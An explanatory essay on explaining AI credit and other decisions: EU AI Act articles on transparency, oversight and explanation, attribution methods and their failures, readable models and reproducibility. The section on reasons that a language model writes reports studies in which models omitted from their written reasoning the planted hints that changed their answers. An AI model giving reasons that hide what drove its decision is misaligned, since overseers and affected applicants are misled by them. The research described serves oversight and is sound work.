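The European Commission, on its page *AI Act*, justifies the Act partly by pointing out that people often cannot find out why a system made a decision, which makes unfair treatment hard to assess. The Act's two main articles on the subject do not go as far as requiring explanations for overseers. They apply to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used to score people for credit. A bank that builds its own model and uses it under its own name is both provider and deployer.

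*Article 13* of the Act, in the European Commission's current edition, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions covering the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and the known circumstances in which it may create risks. The instructions must also describe the system's capabilities for providing information "relevant to explain its output" and include information that helps deployers interpret the output, but both only "where applicable".

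A provider whose network comes with no explanation tool could argue that it has nothing to describe under those items, but it would still have the general duty of transparency, which has no such qualification. Whether it meets that duty then depends on whether someone can interpret the output without an explanation of how the model produced it. For a credit score this is often possible. To interpret 0.206, an officer needs to know that it is a probability of default, over what period, and how often borrowers with similar scores have defaulted. None of this explains why the applicant got that score. It would be harder to argue that someone can interpret the output of a system that labels a scan "suspicious" without indicating where to look.

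*Article 14*, also in the European Commission's edition, deals with human oversight itself and never requires an explanation of an individual output. The provider must deliver the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
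- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Article 14 mentions explanation tools as one possible means of correct interpretation, for which the overseer is to take into account, "for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". If a bank's officers can interpret scores correctly using error rates and good training, the wording gives no reason to insist on a list of influential inputs as well. But if they cannot spot the system's mistakes without such a list, the provider will struggle to show that they can effectively oversee it, as the article's opening paragraph requires. The case for explanation under Article 14 therefore depends on evidence of whether it helps the overseers of the system in question.

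Article 14 sets a stricter rule for identifying people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, though the rule does not require the match to be explained. The rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

Article 26(2) makes the deployer responsible for overseers' competence, training, authority and support, according to the unofficial guide *EU AI Act human oversight*. This addresses part of the problem in Poland's employment service, where some managers forbade overrides.

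Some researchers want to use explanations to satisfy Article 13. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that providers attach a card to each explanation that describes which conclusions a user may draw from it. For example, a doctor who sees how much a patient's age contributed to a risk score might assume that the risk would rise if the patient were older. The card would show whether that holds for this model and similar patients. The paper says that cards "could help" with Article 13, which is a fair reading because the law does not prescribe them.

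### The AI Act's own right to explanation

Under *Article 86*, in the European Commission's edition, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that made a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and the person must consider that it has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights. The system must be listed in Annex III to the Act, other than in its entry for critical infrastructure. EU or national law can also make exceptions.

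The main addition of Article 86 of the AI Act is that it covers decisions that are not based solely on automated processing. If a conscientious officer reviews an applicant's file and refuses it, the applicant may have no claim under Article 22 of the GDPR, but Article 86 could still cover the refusal because the officer relied on the score. Under Article 86(3), the article applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the right, so for a fully automated refusal the applicant would normally use the GDPR. A contribution from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, concludes that Article 86 may have limited practical impact because the GDPR right overshadows it and it covers only high-risk systems.

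The required content also differs, since the deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. For the invented bank, a sufficient letter might state that the model estimated a default probability of 0.206, that the bank refuses loans above 0.20, and that an officer confirmed the debt ratio and found no reason for an exception. The bank could write most of this without a tool for explaining the model. The applicant would still learn about the threshold and the officer's part, which a list of influential inputs leaves out.

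Whether such a letter is enough depends on how courts interpret "meaningful". The European consumer organisation BEUC, which had campaigned for the article, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the information must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. The Court used the same purpose to interpret the GDPR, so it may well do the same here. If it does, a letter that names the debt ratio but does not show how much it mattered could be insufficient.

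### Later dates, and a right that did not move

The duties under Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product safety law, such as medical devices. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 and was published on 24 July.

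Article 86 still applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, because the postponement covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The unofficial edition of *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same date.

It is less clear whether anyone can use the Article 86 right yet. The legislators postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A bank could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk under Annex III until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators postponed three named sections but not this article. Both readings are possible, and until a court decides, a refused applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

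A second obstacle, which may last longer, is the exemption for existing systems. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market or in service before the relevant date only if the systems' design later changes significantly. Because the wording refers to the whole regulation, the exemption appears to cover Article 86 as well as Articles 13 and 14. Recital 39 of the European Parliament and Council's regulation extends it to further units of the same type and model. If the invented bank put its formula into service in 2025 and never changed it, the new duties might never apply to it. The recital leaves unclear whether retraining the formula on newer loans, which would change all four numbers, counts as a significant design change. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

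The legislators gave late technical standards as one reason for the postponement. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, are still developing them, as *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* notes. Once the EU publishes references to these standards in its Official Journal, a provider that follows them will be presumed to comply with the law. Until then, each provider has to judge for itself what "sufficiently transparent" means. The Commission had wanted to link the new deadlines to the standards being ready, but the final law has fixed dates. These dates apply whether or not the standards exist, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

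In a separate proposal in November 2025, the Commission suggested replacing the right under Article 22 of the GDPR not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of the conditions under which organisations may make them. The conditions would be much the same as today's exceptions, but a company could rely on contractual necessity even if a human could have made the decision. This would make automated lending easier to defend. The right to contest a decision, on which the Court based its reasoning in CK's case, would remain. The July 2026 regulation did not amend the GDPR, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still described Article 22 in its existing form in October 2026.

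### Credit notices, feasibility and self-revising algorithms

In the United States, a lender must explain a refusal whether or not a machine made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons, either in the notice or on request. The lender cannot just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. If it used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored. But the official commentary does not require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The invented bank could write "debt ratio" and "missed payments" and leave out how much either would have had to change. Its letter would be easier to produce than the one the EU Court suggested, but less useful to an applicant who wants to know how close the decision was.

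South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, lists explanation and human supervision as separate duties for operators of "high-impact" AI, a category that includes loan screening. As far as is technically feasible, the operator must have a plan for explaining a result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data. An operator of a hard-to-interpret network could therefore argue that an explanation is not feasible, an argument that the EU Court denied to Dun & Bradstreet. India's data protection act is narrower still. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* finds that it gives people a right to a summary of their data and how they are processed, but no right to information about a decision.

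France's Constitutional Council took the strictest position, though only for public administration. In its decision of 12 June 2018 on the new data protection law, it held that the responsible authority must understand and control an algorithm and its changes well enough to explain to the affected person, in detail and in intelligible form, how it was applied to them. An authority therefore may not base an individual decision exclusively on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation. For example, a benefits office could use a learned model that its staff retrain, test and approve once a year, but could not leave decisions entirely to one that rewrites its rules overnight with nobody checking the changes. The duty to explain a decision to the affected person thus limits which systems an authority may use and requires someone inside the authority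 to oversee how they change.

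## How explanations are produced and whether they are true to the model

The EU Court told Dun & Bradstreet to describe the procedure it had actually applied to CK. This is easy for the invented bank because its formula's calculation is the explanation. A bank that uses a large neural network has to run a second procedure to explain the network's output, and that procedure makes its own assumptions. Allen, Gan and Zheng (2023), in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery*, call the first kind of explanation intrinsic and the second post hoc. A post hoc explanation can be wrong even when the model is right, so an overseer who sees only a strange explanation can't tell whether the model or the explanation is wrong.

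### Models that people can read directly

Decision trees, if-then rules and linear formulas are the models that researchers generally accept as readable, according to Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*. A computer can learn any of them from data. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a program called CORELS, which searches for the list of rules that minimises

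(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

The person training the model chooses λ. At λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. CORELS used court records from Broward County, Florida, to produce a list of rules that predicts a new arrest within two years if a defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, or has more than three earlier offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. A judge can apply this list without a computer and see exactly why it made its prediction.

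A readable model can be long and still allow a short explanation of each decision. Rudin imagines a lender with hundreds of rules, any one of which is enough to refuse a loan. An applicant who has a recent delinquency and a high share of delinquent accounts needs to hear only the rule that combines those two facts, and that explanation is exact.

People can still misread such models. In the bank's formula, the weight for a missed payment (0.7) is about 23 times the weight for a point of debt (0.03), but 20 extra points of debt raise z by 0.60, almost as much as a missed payment does. Rudin also concedes that when inputs are correlated, very different linear formulas can predict equally well, so a weight may not describe how the world works. Nobody knows exactly how large a model can get before people can no longer follow it. Guidotti and colleagues found that researchers usually measured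 readability by the model's size, and that none of the work Guidotti and colleagues reviewed had tested how long people take to understand an explanation.

### Attributions and their baselines

An attribution divides a result among the inputs. To compute one, the bank needs a model, a case and a baseline, the real, average or imaginary applicant it compares the case with. In a linear formula, each input's share is its weight times its difference from the baseline. Suppose the bank's average applicant has a debt ratio of 35 percent, 0.3 missed payments and 60 months in the job. The refused applicant's debt then gets a share of 0.03 × 10 = 0.30, missed payments get 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and time in the job gets 0.01 × 20 = 0.20. The shares add up to 0.99, the gap between the average applicant's z of −2.34 and this applicant's −1.35.

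| Baseline | Debt ratio | Missed payments | Months in job | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on every input | +1.35 | +0.70 | −0.40 | Debt ratio |
| Average applicant (35, 0.3, 60) | +0.30 | +0.49 | +0.20 | Missed payments |
| Average approved applicant (25, 0.2, 80) | +0.60 | +0.56 | +0.40 | Debt ratio |

The model and the applicant are the same in every row, but the leading reason changes with the baseline. Time in the job can even count in either direction. The applicant's 40 months lower the risk compared with no time in the job, the baseline for the table of contributions in the first section, but raise it compared with 60 months. "Your short time in the job counted against you" is therefore neither true nor false until the bank names the baseline. A lender that ranks its reasons this way can change the first reason in a refusal letter by choosing another baseline.

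The log-odds are a convenient case because the inputs simply add up. The probability is harder to divide, because the effect of one input depends on the others. Starting from the average applicant, changing only the debt ratio to 45 percent raises the probability by 2.7 percentage points. If the bank changes the other two inputs first, the same change in debt adds 4.5 points. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, which averages each player's contribution over every order in which the players could join. For a model with n inputs, the share of input i is

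φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of inputs other than i, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The sum covers every S, including the empty set. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For the refused applicant, debt contributes 3.6 percentage points, missed payments 5.8 and the job 2.4, which add up to the rise from 8.8 to 20.6 percent.

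Three inputs require eight runs of the model, but 20 require more than a million, so SHAP, a method that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, usually estimates the shares from a sample. *Machine and Deep Learning for Credit Scoring* (2024) lists its advantages: the shares add up to the output, a missing input gets no share, and if the model changes so that an input contributes more, that input's share does not fall. The software does not always have these properties. Leblanc points out that TreeSHAP, a fast version for models built from decision trees, can give a share to an input that has no influence on the prediction.

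The formula also doesn't define what it means for an input to be absent. One option is to replace it with baseline values regardless of the other inputs, which can create impossible people, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. The other is to use values typical of people who share the known facts. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain that the two options give the same result only when the inputs are independent of one another. Suppose the bank's tool also receives each applicant's income but doesn't use it. Under the second option, income can still get a share because people on low incomes tend to have higher debt ratios. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and they want researchers to report these alongside the result.

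### Fitting a line near one case

LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced in 2016, approximates the model around a single case. The program makes many slightly altered copies x′ of the applicant x and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple linear formula g to the model's outputs f, giving more weight to the closest copies. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, write this as minimising

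Σ π(x′) (f(x′) − g(x′))² + Ω(g), with π(x′) = exp(−‖x′ − x‖² / σ²)

The term Ω(g) penalises formulas that use many inputs, and σ sets how far the neighbourhood extends. Very close to the refused applicant, the fitted formula's output rises by about 0.5 percentage points for each point of debt and 11.4 for each missed payment, and falls by 0.16 for each month in the job.

These rates of change hold only near the case being explained. The line predicts that removing the missed payment would lower the probability by 11.4 points, but the real fall is 9.2. The error can be larger where the model's output bends more sharply. In the small network described earlier, each point of debt raised the risk score by 0.05 up to a ratio of 50 percent and lowered it by 0.03 above that. A line centred on 50 percent, with equal weight on both sides, has a slope of 0.01, which is wrong on both sides. Because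 the altered copies are random, a second run can also give a different ranking. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found that rerunning LIME changed the ranking more than grouping an input's values into bands did.

A rough linear approximation can still expose a gross error. In LIME's best-known demonstration, which Guidotti and colleagues recount, it revealed that a program for telling wolves from huskies was recognising wolves by the snow in the background. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately trained the program to have this flaw, so the example shows that LIME can find such a problem, but not how often it finds one that nobody planted.

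### Counterfactual explanations

For a counterfactual explanation, the bank needs the model, the case and a measure of how large a change is. A program then searches for the smallest change that would reverse the decision:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to p(x′) ≤ 0.20

As before, the refused applicant would be approved with no missed payment (0.114) or with a debt ratio of 43 percent (0.196). Many combinations would also work, such as a ratio of 44 percent with 42 months in the job (0.198). Which change is smallest depends on how change is measured, and the model doesn't determine that. In raw units, one missed payment is a smaller change than two points of debt ratio. If the program first divides each change by how much applicants usually differ on that input, the debt change will probably be smaller.

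The first answer helps an applicant dispute a wrong record, while the second suggests something the applicant could do. Rudin argues that a lender should suggest the change the applicant would find least burdensome. She adds that the lender rarely knows which change that is, and that the applicant's view can shift once they try to follow the advice.

A large advantage of counterfactuals is that anyone with access to the model can check them by entering the altered facts and reading the score. But a true counterfactual can be terrible advice. Suppose the small network refuses anyone with a risk score above 0.80, and an applicant with a debt ratio of 55 percent scores 0.85. Cutting the ratio to 46 percent would bring approval, but so would the smaller change of raising it to 57 percent. The applicant should not be advised to take on more debt, but this counterfactual is valuable to an overseer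 because it shows that the model lowers the risk score when debt is very heavy.

### Testing whether an attribution is faithful

A test of faithfulness compares what an explanation implies with how the model behaves. The simplest measures a simpler stand-in's fidelity to the model, as researchers did with extracted rules. High fidelity is not enough. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a secret commercial system that American courts use to predict reoffending. Reporters at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race mattered even after they allowed for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because age and criminal history are correlated with race and COMPAS does not appear to be linear. A stand-in can match a system's answers by using inputs that the system ignores. (Whether the scores treat racial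 groups unfairly is a separate question, which nobody can answer just by listing the inputs.)

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested saliency maps, attributions that highlight the important parts of an image. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, and compared the maps before and after. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the training images. A map that hardly changes under these tests can't show what the network learned.

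Plain gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly, passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while working backwards through the network, failed. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient along a path from a baseline image to the real one, gave a mixed result. After randomisation, the pattern of positive and negative values in its maps no longer matched the original, but the maps still showed the outline of the bird in the picture, so someone judging by eye could have taken them for good explanations.

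Later work weakened the case for using the check to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task, and that guided backpropagation passes a modified version. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, proved that a map of pure noise scores very well, because noise before randomisation doesn't resemble noise after it. They also covered parts of images with blurred patches to see which maps best predicted the effect on the output. On this test, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients. The two tests give different results partly because randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones unchanged, so a faithful map should keep some of its shape. A map that never changes is still suspect, but an overseer can't conclude much from one that does.

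Even a saliency map that passes every check may explain little. Rudin gives the example of a photograph of a husky, where the highlighted areas look essentially the same whether the map is meant to explain why the animal might be a husky or why it might be a flute. The map shows which parts of the image the network uses, but not how it uses them.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether a person can use an attribution to work out how a model would respond to a change in an input. It considers methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference from the baseline, and linear if, when a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each share depends only on that input's function. The paper proves that for any case, input and attribution,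 a flexible enough class of models contains one whose output rises with that input near the case and one whose output falls, both with exactly that attribution. The proof leaves the model unchanged near the case and alters it further away, near the baseline, until the shares come out as required. So if a way of reading attributions correctly identifies each rising model at least 90 percent of the time, it also mistakes some falling models for rising ones at least 90 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

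In the small network, for example, an applicant with a debt ratio of 55 percent has a risk score 0.60 higher than at the baseline ratio of 35 percent, so debt gets a share of +0.60. But the risk score rises further as the ratio falls from 55 to 50 percent, and it drops below its original level only when the ratio is under 47 percent. A loan officer who saw the +0.60 would naturally but wrongly conclude that a little less debt would help.

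The theorem's worst case might never arise in networks trained on real data, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of them tables (including one on credit approval) and three of them images. For 20 examples per data set, they computed attributions and used them to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. They then checked the predictions by running the networks on altered inputs. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, which makes sense because they measure how the network behaves near the example. On images, every method was close to chance. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) reports more favorable results for both SHAP and LIME, finding that they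 usually identify the most important inputs but do not get the direction of change entirely right.

SHAP's shares correctly divide the difference from a baseline, and the mistake is using them to answer a different question. Even that use is safe for the bank's formula, because a linear model responds in the same way everywhere. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model many times. If a model's output cannot change faster than a known rate, their formula implies that five random trials would detect 92 percent of cases in which a 5 percent change in one input moves the output by 1 percent. For ten inputs changing together, the number of trials rises to about 20,000, which a bank could run for a disputed loan.

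### When methods disagree

Data scientists often run several explanation methods on the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had seen them disagree. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers also compared six methods on four data sets, measuring whether two explanations shared their top inputs, ranked them in the same order and gave them the same direction of effect. On a neural network trained on COMPAS data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally worse on German Credit, a standard data set of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 inputs.

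Much of this disagreement seems to arise because the methods measure different things. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the case, both measure rates of change, and they agreed strongly. Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies each gradient by the input both estimate shares, and they agreed too. Agreement between the two groups was poor. In the bank's formula, time in the job has a negative rate of change but a positive share compared with the average applicant, so the two kinds of measurement can conflict even when both are correct. Sarpong and Commey say that asking which of two conflicting attributions is correct is usually the wrong question. That is too generous to methods that fail to measure what they are meant to measure, but it fits this pattern well.

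In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*XALIGN* (2026), which also uses German Credit, treats agreement between methods as a practical sign that an explanation is robust, and disagreement as a reason to look more closely before acting. Looking more closely when methods disagree is sound advice, but relying on agreement is risky because methods that share an assumption can agree and both be wrong. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that the methods disagree less. This may produce simpler models that are easier to explain, but it also makes agreement weaker evidence that an explanation is true, because the developers have selected for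 agreement.

*The Attribution Impossibility (2026)* contains a computer-checked proof that when inputs are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Two equally accurate models may differ in which of two correlated inputs they rely on more, so a ranking that stays the same for both models must either be wrong about one of them or leave the order of those inputs unspecified.

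### Reasons that a language model writes

Loan officers dislike reading lists of signed numbers, so some developers have a language model turn the numbers into a paragraph. Pratama and Tseng built such a system for credit decisions. It passed the four largest attributions to phi-2, a small Microsoft model with 2.7 billion weights, along with the applicant's details and instructions to explain how the factors changed the risk. In the case they audited, a 34-year-old tenant earning $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the scoring model put the chance of default at 94 percent. The size of the loan had by far the largest attribution, but the paragraph omitted it. The paragraph instead gave the applicant's age, income and purpose for borrowing as the reasons for the risk, although the attributions showed that all three lowered it.

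This is a single case with a model that is weak by current standards, so it gives no error rate. Pratama and Tseng suspect that the language model fell back on common beliefs about borrowers, such as that ventures are risky. They propose checking automatically that the text names only factors the language model was given, gets their direction right and includes the largest one. If a text fails, the system should use a fixed template instead. These checks would have caught the bad paragraph, but a text that passes them can still misrepresent how the decision was made if the attributions behind it are wrong.

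The checks are also impossible when the language model makes the decision itself, because there is no separate list to compare its reasons with. The model generates its explanation as text, and nothing in that process forces the reasons to match the computation behind the decision. For example, the model that described carrying the one had actually added the numbers another way. Researchers therefore add something to the input that may influence the decision and check whether the explanation mentions it. A bank could submit the same application twice, once with a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. If the note changes the decision to a refusal and the written reasons mention only debt, the explanation has left out something that affected the decision.

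In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues arranged the examples in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct answer was always (A). The models of the time then chose (A) more often, but almost never gave the pattern as a reason. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, raised hopes of more faithful explanations. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic inserted hints into questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 percent of cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39 percent. Working that left out the hint tended to be longer than working that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Further training to get answers right made the model mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled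 off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on another.

Newer models have replaced both of these, and their rates could be quite different. Even with better models, the method can only detect influences that researchers thought to plant, and an overseer reading the reasons for a real refusal doesn't know what to look for. Written working can still help, because anyone can find a mistake that appears in it, such as a misread debt ratio. But a factor's absence from the working is poor evidence that it didn't affect the decision.

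### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read, rather than black boxes with separate explanations. She reasons that if an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and if it is wrong in a tenth of cases, the user does not know which tenth.

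This argument applies to stand-ins meant to imitate a whole model, but not to every explanation. The statement "With a debt ratio of 43 percent, the model would have given 0.196" is completely true, though it leaves out nearly everything about the model. That incompleteness is a defect, but it does not make the statement false.

Rudin's practical arguments are harder to dismiss. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1 percent of them, nearly three quarters of the forms will contain at least one mistake, and a secret formula makes it hard to see how the mistake affected the score. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. With a readable model, they would see that this was missing and could allow for it.

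Rudin calls it a myth that readable models are less accurate, at least for tables of meaningful facts. The three-rule list from Broward County was about as accurate as COMPAS. In a 2018 contest, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. One team submitted a readable model instead and won a prize, and Rudin reports that black boxes predicted no better on the contest's data. Rudin also hypothesizes that when data are limited, very many different models fit them about equally well, and a large enough collection of such models probably includes a readable one. The hypothesis does not cover how hard that model is to find.

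Pratama and Tseng, by contrast, found that a less readable model performed better. On 32,581 loan applications, their combination of several models scored 0.954 on the measure used for the pneumonia models, and logistic regression scored 0.866. In the test data, at the thresholds they chose, logistic regression wrongly refused 570 of 5,095 good borrowers and missed 473 defaults, while the combination wrongly refused 40 and missed 364. That difference matters to lenders and to the 530 additional people refused. But plain logistic regression is a weak benchmark for readable models. The comparison did not include a rule list or the kind of additive model that Caruana's team used for pneumonia, so we don't know how much worse the best readable model would perform on these data, if at all. The combination's predicted probabilities also differed greatly from actual default rates, which matters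 to a bank that refuses everyone with a predicted default probability above 0.20.

Replacing a black box with a readable model of equal accuracy can change the reasons for decisions. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examined 200 cases in which logistic regression and a tree-based model made the same prediction. In 99.5 percent of them, the two models differed on at least one of the three most important inputs. The readable model's reasons are the true reasons for its own decisions, but they don't show how the black box made its decisions.

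Images and text are a bigger problem for Rudin, because a short formula over pixels or words means nothing to a reader. Rudin's colleagues built networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures. Such a network might call a bird a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows, and it computes its final answer as a weighted sum of those resemblances. Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the ordinary networks they started from. A person can see which patches matched, but an ordinary deep network still computes the resemblance, so why two patches count as alike may remain unclear. Rudin offers no equivalent for large language models, which hardly existed in 2018, and the readable sparse language models that OpenAI has since built are small and expensive. Gambhir and colleagues treat readability as a design choice that makes a model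 somewhat less flexible, which describes text and images better than Rudin's position does.

Leblanc objects to the choice between readable models and post hoc tools. Even a readable model does not show everything an overseer might want to know, such as which training cases influenced it most or what change would reverse a decision. Post hoc tools can provide this information, and with a readable model the bank's staff can check it against the formula.

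Rudin proposes two laws. The stricter would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. The milder would make any organisation that introduces a black box report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Under the milder rule, a lender like the one in Pratama and Tseng's experiment would have to try a good additive model or rule list and publish the result alongside the 0.866 for logistic regression. A regulator could then see how many good borrowers the readable model would turn away.

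## Whether decisions and explanations can be reproduced

A bank's staff can see how a readable model arrived at a score, but they can't tell from the model whether they would get the same score, or even the same model, if they repeated the work. This matters when an applicant disputes a January refusal in March, because the overseer's first job is to reproduce the original result.

### Four results that can come back the same

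At the invented bank, an overseer could try to reproduce four things. The output for one case is reproduced if entering the applicant's facts into January's formula again gives 0.206. The model is reproduced if retraining on the same past loans gives the same four numbers, and the explanation if the attribution tool again ranks the debt ratio first. A scientific conclusion, such as that missed payments predict default, is reproduced if another researcher confirms it with another bank's records.

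*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar scale. An experiment is outcome reproducible if a repeat gives the same or similar outputs. It is interpretation reproducible if the outputs and analysis differ but researchers still draw the same conclusion. Interpretation reproducibility is often enough for a scientist but can be too weak a standard for an applicant. If retraining gave a missed payment a weight of 0.66 instead of 0.70, researchers would still conclude that missed payments raise the risk, but the refused applicant's probability of default would fall to 0.199 and the bank would lend.

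Terminology varies here too. Allen and colleagues use "reproducibility" for getting exactly the same result from the same data and steps, and "replicability" for getting a similar result in an independent study. In *Reproducibility of Machine Learning*, Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues (2023) add "repeatability" for a team repeating its own work. Lawyers and judges often use "replicate" to mean computing the same score again.

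How well others can reproduce a team's results depends on what the team shares. Semmelrock and colleagues distinguish four levels: a written description alone, a description with code, a description with data, and all three. Someone who has all three is most likely to get the same answer, but will also repeat any mistake in the code or data. If a clerk has copied another customer's missed payment into the file, every rerun with that file gives the same result, 0.206. To catch the mistake, someone has to start again from the applicant's own records.

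### Readable models and repeatable results

Readability and reproducibility can occur in any combination:

| | The result comes back the same | The result changes |
|---|---|---|
| **People can read the model** | The bank's formula, run again on archived facts | A decision tree whose rules change each time the bank trains it on a different sample of old loans |
| **People cannot read the model** | A fixed neural network, run again on the same machine with archived facts | A network that a supplier retrains every week without keeping the old version |

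A decision tree can pass one test of reproducibility and fail another. Suppose a bank trains a tree to predict loan defaults. The tree begins with the question that best separates defaulters from other borrowers. If debt ratio and missed payments do this almost equally well, swapping a few loans in the sample can change the first question, and then every question below it. Anyone can read either tree, and once the bank has fixed one of them, it always gives the same output for the same input.

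Albertoni and colleagues hold that a model's lack of interpretability "additionally reduces" its reproducibility. They don't test this, and the evidence in their review points more to poor documentation as the obstacle. They describe a study in which Edward Raff tried to rebuild the methods of 255 machine learning papers without using the original code. Papers that specified their settings were easier to reproduce, and releasing code was not enough by itself. Lack of access to data is another obstacle. Semmelrock and colleagues cite a review in which only 16 of 257 publications on machine learning for medical scans shared their data or used public data. Nobody could exactly repeat the other studies without their data, even if the models were simple.

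Readable models are often easier to reproduce because they are short. A bank can print its whole scoring formula in a letter, and an applicant can then check the score with a calculator. If the bank used a large neural network instead, it would have to hand over an enormous file and the software to run it before anyone could check the score.

Gambhir and colleagues want reproducible workflows to be somewhat interpretable, but they also describe the ability to retrain a model as "orthogonal" to understanding its mechanism. These statements can both hold if the first is about people following a procedure and the second is about the finished model. *DOME* (Walsh, Fishman and colleagues, 2020), a set of recommendations for machine learning in biology, distinguishes interpretability from reproducibility more clearly. It calls them equally important and asks researchers separately whether the model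 is a black box and whether others can get the code and settings.

*Prescriptive and Descriptive Approaches to Machine-Learning Transparency* (Adkins, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2022) counts reproducibility as a form of transparency, alongside documentation and interpretability. It argues that people who can rerun and retrain a system can test it on their own data and find its faults. It is right that access helps. An overseer who can run the bank's model at will can change the debt ratio to 43 percent, see the decision change, and so produce a counterfactual explanation. But getting 0.206 a second time does not explain the decision. Calling both reproducibility and interpretability "transparency" makes it easy for a supplier to offer one when the overseer needs the other.

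### Seeds, rounding and sampling

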